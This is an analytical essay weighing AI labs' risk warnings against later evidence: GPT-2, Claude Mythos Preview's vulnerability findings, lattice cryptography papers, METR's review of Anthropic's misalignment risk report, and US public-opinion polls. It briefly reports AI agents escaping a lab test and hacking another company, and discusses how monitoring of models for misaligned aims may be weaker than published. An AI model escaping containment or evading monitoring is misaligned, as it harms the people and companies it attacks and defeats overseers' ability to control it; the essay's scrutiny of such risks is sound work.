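Only the fall of 0.42 supports the diversion argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Based on the June results alone, a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either likelihood or impact is improbable.

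Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. One set of headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the experiments took place well before the warnings of 2026. Still, they were a fair test of the simplest version of the diversion argument, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or job loss, and the results counted against it.

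### Why the public's concern doesn't settle the matter

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats these experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about surveillance, but a parliamentary committee with limited days, a foundation with a limited budget, or a newspaper with one AI reporter may have to choose which danger to work on.

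Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI in a year, all about present harms. After a wave of warnings it holds sixteen, eight on catastrophe and eight on present harms. Total attention to AI has risen by 60%, but hearings on present harms have fallen by two. If the committee had instead held twenty hearings, with twelve on present harms, the warnings might have helped both causes. Voters' opinions could be unchanged in both cases, so surveys can't distinguish them.

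Swoboda and colleagues looked for effects on investors, companies and politicians. They restate the diversion argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while advocating self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and makes politicians write laws about future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms.

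They found little support for any of the four effects. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Google's chief executive responded publicly when its image generator produced biased pictures, so companies don't talk only about future risks. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems.

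On the other premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that the amount of attention is not always fixed, and that regulating current systems may also reduce future dangers. They accept that there are some trade-offs, because work such as removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction. But they conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

Their analysis is careful about cause and effect, but much of it consists of counterexamples. Newsom's signature on a deepfake bill shows only that one politician wasn't completely distracted. Funding for AI ethics groups continued, but it might have grown faster without the competition. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks.

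The White House Accord is better evidence for one of the four effects than anything Swoboda and colleagues could consider. Executives sat at the president's table and agreed to regulate themselves. The reported commitments concern the safety and control of models and do not cover discrimination, job loss or military use. On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times. This is close to what Shoker feared. But Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a series of actual safety failures. Trump had also called the larger danger a hoax, so he hardly needed talk of extinction as a reason to support data centres.

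Researchers could test the institutional version by counting hearings, bills, grants and news stories about present harms before and after September 2026. They would have to compare the counts with earlier trends, since the midterm elections and the hacking incidents also changed what politicians and reporters worked on. Counting bills would still miss some of the effect, because a legislator can introduce a bill on surveillance and then spend no time on it.

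## Past warnings checked against later evidence

Outsiders can eventually compare a lab's warning with what happened, whatever the lab gains from issuing it. Three well-known cases from 2019 to December 2026 show that predictions about what a model can do may turn out very differently from predictions that it will harm people as a result.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and published a version 8% of the size, according to MIT Technology Review. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the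 announcement.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more tentative than its reputation suggests. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and wanted to give people time to discuss the consequences before that happened. It also acknowledged that getting a good sample took a few tries and that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water.

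Academics who worked on language processing mostly reacted badly. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to generate media hype. One researcher objected that journalists had early access to the results under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for sending reporters an email that mixed news of one model with the ethics of releasing models in general. News outlets then ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, although OpenAI had said only that it couldn't be sure the model was safe.

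Howard took the danger more seriously than his colleagues did, but doubted that secrecy would contain it for long. He estimated that reproducing GPT-2 in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore stop a hobbyist but not a government that wanted to spread disinformation. He thought releasing it would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave fewer people able to build defences, and he said he didn't know which was worse.

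OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do was accurate. Outsiders could test the small model, and OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the full one. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In research at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

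OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019) and said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had noticed people discussing spam and phishing but had found no instance of either, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

A student's experiment the week before showed that misuse was at least possible. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes using GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. A federal website accepted them, and they made up 55.3% of all comments received on the proposal. When 108 people tried to tell his comments from the others, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. He then withdrew the comments. Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February, so withholding the larger versions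 would not have prevented someone from doing the same maliciously.

If readers can't recognise machine-written text, some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. Detection software doesn't solve this problem. *Tortured phrases* (2021) describes running a GPT-2 detector over the abstracts of journal articles. The detector flagged suspicious abstracts, but also text that had merely been through automatic translation. Still, OpenAI said it feared deception and abuse "at scale", and a very large campaign should leave other traces, such as networks of fake accounts. The staged release could explain a lack of misuse in the first nine months, but not after that, when anyone could download the full model. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in particular therefore look exaggerated, though it was right that convincing fake text was becoming cheap to produce.

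GPT-2 has become a standard example for people who accuse labs of raising false alarms. Joshua Saxe made that accusation in a parable in July 2026. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a reader replying to Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2. The accusation fits the 2019 headlines better than it fits OpenAI's announcement. But most people saw only the headlines, so they had good reason to remember a confident warning that did not come true.

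### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, though a draft of the announcement had leaked twelve days earlier through a configuration error, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

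Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws the model had found, because nobody had repaired them yet and attackers could have used the information. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

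In April, Anthropic published hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from April. A match shows that the company had already written the document by then and didn't invent the finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious.

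### The objections to Anthropic's claims

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, at first praised Anthropic's restraint, though he suspected the danger was overstated. He was harsher a day after the announcement, writing in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". He argued that Anthropic had tested the model on software with some of its normal protections turned off, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the new model was only incrementally better than earlier ones.

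The computer scientist Cal Newport developed the last two points in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. He noted that Anthropic had credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 exploitable flaws. On one security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. He also cited an experiment by the security company AISLE in which eight existing models, some of them cheap, all identified a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a notable discovery.

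Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated tools or report its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reported a flaw that wasn't there. In her view, keeping the model private helped the company's image and prevented experts from validating its claims. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, added that Anthropic's 244-page technical report on the model contained no count of the flaws.

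Khlaaf's objection also weakens the argument from smaller models. According to AISLE's own report, which a reader quoted below Newport's article, the researchers gave each model the faulty code directly, often with a hint, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false reports, so only about one report in fifty will be real. AISLE's experiment tested recognition, which is useful, but most of the work is in the search. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

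Whether progress was incremental depends partly on the measure. On the benchmark that Newport cites, the share of failures fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Carlini and colleagues reported a much larger change in the ability to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Marcus was right that these attacks would not have worked against a normal, fully protected browser, but the comparison is still informative because Anthropic ran the same experiment on both models.

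The best early evidence came from outside the company. By late May, Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. These results are hard to reconcile with Newport's earlier suggestion that the model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

### Flaws confirmed and flaws repaired

In May Anthropic began publishing a running count of the flaws its models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Volunteers called maintainers keep much of this software working. The May figures come from Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The later figures come from Anthropic (2026).

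| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Findings that reviewers had examined | 1,752, all rated serious by the model | 6,376, of any severity |
| Share of those that were real | 90.6% | 94.2% |

This largely answers Khlaaf's question about false positives. Fewer than a tenth of the findings that reviewers examined were wrong. But Anthropic engaged the security firms that did nearly all of the reviewing, and by November they had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, giving priority to serious ones. The rest could be wrong more often. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the findings counted as real also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The counts cover other Claude models too, so they can't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

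Anthropic's claims about severity have held up less well. In April, the company's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% of the findings that the model rated high or critical as real and at least high in severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws about five months after the launch. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may also prefer to think its flaws are minor. Even at the rate found in May, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical would be real and serious, so Anthropic's claim of "thousands" is probably still right.

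The model reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability, according to Garrity's explanation of an account by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Volunteers then searched curl themselves and found 18 more vulnerabilities of low or medium severity, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One project can't overturn an average over hundreds, but this one suggests that the model's scan missed real flaws as well as reporting false ones.

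Few of the flaws have been repaired. The security expert Bruce Schneier was pleased that Anthropic was finding so many, but he called the data "fishy" and complained that the company refused to release details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of repairs: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period, the company was probably missing some patches, and too few people were available to do the work. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

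By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported in May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 61% of them would still have had no known patch. Some of the flaws may have been duplicates, which Anthropic removed from its totals in November. Even so, the early date of the first count can't explain most of the shortfall. The remaining possible explanations are overworked maintainers, missed patches and flaws that nobody considered urgent.

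Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patched findings, while its detailed ledger showed 202. He doubted that the share of real findings was so high, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that someone had already reported the flaw. Garrity still concluded that AI tools were extremely valuable for finding flaws.

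### How companies and governments responded

Banks and governments took Anthropic's warning seriously enough to get involved. JPMorganChase joined at the launch, and Anthropic reports that the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The company also discussed the model with American officials and planned to extend access with the help of allied governments. Their involvement is fairly weak evidence of danger, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and any bank would want to look for flaws in its own systems.

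Repairs are more informative because they take engineers' time. By Anthropic's account, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Epoch AI also found a jump in the number of serious flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed. It attributes some of the increase to easier discovery, but warns there may be other causes.

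None of this shows that a general release would have caused severe damage. Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview generally, so nobody could observe the result. The prediction that other developers would soon have similar models was correct, since OpenAI's had broken into a harder AISI network by December. Unrepaired flaws also make the danger more plausible. But only documented serious attacks that depended on models like these would confirm the claim about harm, and it would take a sustained period of wide availability without many such attacks to refute it.

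### The lattice cryptography papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice systems protect information with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Governments and companies are moving to these systems because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. One paper presented a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system.

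As with the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders could check the proofs without access to the model, in this case with the Lean software. This made the capability claim much easier to verify than it had been for Mythos Preview. Deciding what the result meant for real systems still required experts. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and digital signatures (ML-DSA). The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. Its assessment also dates from November, so it had probably seen the results before the public did.

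On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The Record headlined its report *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

The result can be important without breaking anything, because an algorithm can greatly slow the rate at which a problem gets harder and still leave it too hard to solve at a particular size. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, though still faster than any fixed power of its size. In an invented example, an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a new one takes n raised to the power log₂ n. At n = 1,024, the old method needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰. That is an enormous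 improvement mathematically, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about a million trillion trillion steps, which is still far too many to run in practice.

It would also be a mistake to treat the panel's conclusion as permanent. Attacks on encryption often begin as theory and need less computation as people refine them, and the panel expected this one to improve. The panel's advice suits a result that threatens nothing today but gives designers a reason to watch certain kinds of lattice more closely.

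Other news that week made it easier to read too much into the papers. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency clarified that these discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. Someone who conflated the two stories could easily have believed that AI had broken both today's encryption and its replacement.

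The *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026). They had restricted access to the unpublished findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

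Outsiders can check the lattice proofs but not the unpublished discoveries. The officials' advice is some evidence that the weaknesses are real, since governments don't lightly tell everyone to change their encryption sooner. But the public has to trust the officials as well as the labs.

### Which claims held up

| Case | Claim about capability | Claim about harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Held up | Possible in a demonstration, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of real misuse |
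| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly held up, though the model overrated the severity of flaws | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Lattice cryptography | Held up | No break in current standards, though the attack may improve |

Later evidence supported the labs' claims about capability in all three cases, even though the labs had a commercial motive to exaggerate. They were probably accurate because they expected others to check. GPT-2's developers knew that competitors could rebuild it, and Anthropic knew that maintainers would read its reports. Three famous cases are not a fair sample of everything labs have claimed, so they don't reliably show how often such claims are accurate.

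Evidence has not yet clearly confirmed both claims in any case. That doesn't make the warnings about harm false, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly wrote that harm could happen, which is hard to refute.

### What an independent check can reach

Outsiders could read the articles GPT-2 wrote, repair the flaws Claude found and run the lattice proofs. They have much less to examine when judging whether a model would act against its developer's wishes while nobody was watching. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, shows how far an independent check can go on such a question.

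METR reviewed a reassurance rather than a warning. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well.

METR's agreement is short-lived because it rests on a limit on the models' ability rather than on a safeguard that may go on working when a lab releases a stronger model. The limit no longer applies once a model exceeds it. The review appeared three months after the date it assessed, and a model can improve a great deal in that time. Anyone who cited the agreement in December as evidence about the newest internal models would be applying it to models it didn't cover.

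METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The shared conclusion should therefore reassure readers much less, because a low-risk finding is weaker evidence when the assessment could easily have missed a high risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment would call it low 90% of the time when it is low. If the assessment would also call a high risk low 60% of the time, a low-risk finding should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If it would make that mistake just 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

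METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report, and they led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and could not have discovered this alone. There may be good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could teach people how to evade the monitoring. But METR could tell the public only its conclusion, so readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

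That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't sell Claude. METR also called the report far from adequate, which suggests that it isn't afraid of offending Anthropic. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get access, and this is a weakness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that auditors might fear losing early access to a model if they published unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board choose who receives access. That proposal is more relevant now that companies can pick their own auditors under the White House Accord.

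A neutral board could send evaluators into a lab, but they would still depend on the lab's records of what its models had done, and on tests that a model might recognise as tests. They could be much more confident about whether a model can break into a network than about whether it would ever try to do so against its developer's wishes.

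## Whom the public believes

Most Americans share the labs' stated fear of AI but don't trust the people who run the labs. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Yet 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom had been warning of this danger that month. 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

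If 73% of adults are concerned about AI and 74% distrust the best-known people who describe its dangers, at least 47% must be both concerned and distrustful, and the true share is probably higher.

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "trust". Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, not about the warnings. A person may doubt that a company's leaders tell the truth, or may doubt that they will handle a dangerous technology responsibly. Only the first doubt is a reason to dismiss a warning. Someone with only the second doubt can believe the warning and trust the company less because of it.

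A June 2025 survey reported by Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring the second doubt. It covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Opinion was much more evenly divided than Quinnipiac found, though the countries, dates and questions all differ.

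Many Americans also seem to fear a different danger from the one Hubinger described. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents harming it on their own. Someone who fears what powerful people will do with AI may well count the labs' leaders among those people.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

A Politico poll asked directly whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the poll from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. About half said the leaders do believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said such statements were marketing, intended to make AI products appear more powerful or important.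 The remaining quarter or so gave neither answer.

The marketing theory was more prominent in commentary than this result suggests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported on 9 September that people widely treated Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the sceptics in Politico's poll as "a loud minority", which seems fair. He also concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but this goes further than the poll question did, because people can think a speaker is sincere but mistaken.

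People can also accept the danger without believing that those who warn of it are sincere. In the same poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but only about half thought the leaders were sincere. So at least roughly 13% saw the risk but did not say that the leaders believed their own warnings.

As reported, people answering Politico's question also had to choose between belief and marketing, although a company can profit from a belief it sincerely holds. When an earlier CBS News poll asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Someone who holds that view could still have told Politico that the leaders really are afraid.

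Distrust of technology executives is older than the recent warnings. In August 2023, 82% of US voters said they did not trust these executives to regulate themselves, according to a collection of polls by Public Citizen, one of the groups that later sued the labs.

### How strongly people hold the belief

The share of people who fear AI depends heavily on how strong a claim they are asked to endorse. Being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen commits a respondent to little, and 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that answer. Fewer people will say that extinction is likely, and very few treat AI as a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, that covered both extinction and AI's importance as a political issue.

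| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| There was at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| That risk was significant or almost certain | 37% | The Express Tribune |
| Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
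| AI was one of their two most important issues | 6% | Jain |

The last two rows describe voters before the September warnings, so AI may have become more important to people since. One voter in four thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. These voters made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

One possible explanation is that people don't care. But some may have agreed that extinction was likely without having thought much about it, and others may think it is too far away or that politicians can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that AI made him think of the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

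Wording also affects how many people seem to want AI development to stop. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

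### Whether opinion moved after the September warnings

If the labs' warnings had greatly changed public opinion, polls from late September should differ from those taken in the spring. The best comparison is Quinnipiac's recurring question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good* gives the earlier results, the latest from a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults.

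Several pollsters have also asked about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey, and YouGov (2026) reports one from May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, after the warnings.

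| Opinion | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February, Pew Research Center), 71% (May, YouGov) | 64% (Ortutay and Sanders) |

Neither row shows a jump. The fall from 55% to 53% could be chance. The figures on speed are harder to compare because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly. One extra answer option can therefore move the result by 12 percentage points, which is more than the difference between any two of these polls.

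Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that separate tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup found that opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%.

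General dislike of AI and fear that it will cause human extinction may not move together, and some evidence suggests the fear has grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals took place over three years, so one month's warnings can't explain it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

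Even a clear rise between spring and late September could not have been attributed to the September warnings alone, because the Hugging Face break-in came to light during the summer. The polls are consistent with the warnings having a small effect, or a larger effect only on fear of extinction. They give little support to the idea that the labs frightened a previously calm public.

### Executives' opinions and an actual incident

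The research firm Engagious happened to test messages about AI risk before and after the details of the Hugging Face incident became widely known. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it.

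The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents escaped from a lab's test and hacked another company. This had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

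This evidence is suggestive at best. Focus groups are small, and Engagious chose these participants by ideology and sex, so they don't represent the public. It also didn't randomly assign people to a script. The August groups may have been easier to persuade for reasons unrelated to the script, and other news between the two rounds could have affected them.

The script had changed in other ways. In July its argument was that AI was making people dumber, which AI users rejected because they didn't think this was true of them. In August its argument was that AI was dehumanising, which listeners received much better. The new version also included an open acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. Listeners who already agreed with the first half of the script may have been more willing to accept the second.

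Even a perfect version of this test would not show that the executives' lack of credibility was the problem. The test compared somebody's opinion with an event, so the result fits equally well with people wanting to see that something has actually gone wrong. Conservatives might have been just as unmoved by a warning from a university professor.

Engagious also found that its July participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The 86% who wanted independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll may therefore include many people who don't believe the labs' worst warnings and want rules for other reasons.

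The participants were also skeptical of the industry's good news. When Engagious played them an optimistic script, they doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy, so they were not simply believing whatever AI companies say.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers rather than different kinds of evidence. They wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, testing three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18.

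Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, this held across all demographic groups, but in the results existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so it shows which messages they prefer but not how persuasive each one is. Even if every message had persuaded people, one theme would still have come last. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best and worst almost equally often.

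Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about extinction because reminders of death make them defensive. Their data give some reason to doubt this, since messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also threaten death on an enormous scale, did moderately well. People may find such weapons easier to picture because they know that countries have built and used them. That would fit the reaction to the Hugging Face account, which also gave people something definite to imagine.

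Extinction can score low in the test even when polls show high concern, because the test measured what would move people to act. A voter can think extinction likely and still be more willing to sign a petition about her children's school. The result also doesn't mean that warnings of extinction reduce concern about nearer harms, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mostly contradicted that idea. The test predates the events of 2026, and the same messages might score differently now.

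### A warning from outside the labs

People outside the AI labs also warn about extinction. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience's opinions before and after the event.

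About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched before-and-after surveys for 89 of them. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

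People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was already about three times that of AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. There was no comparison group, and some may have raised their answers because the speaker plainly wanted them to. Soares also co-wrote the study. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers, at least immediately afterward. Nobody from a lab gave the same talk to a similar audience, so the study can't show whether Soares was persuasive because he didn't work for one.

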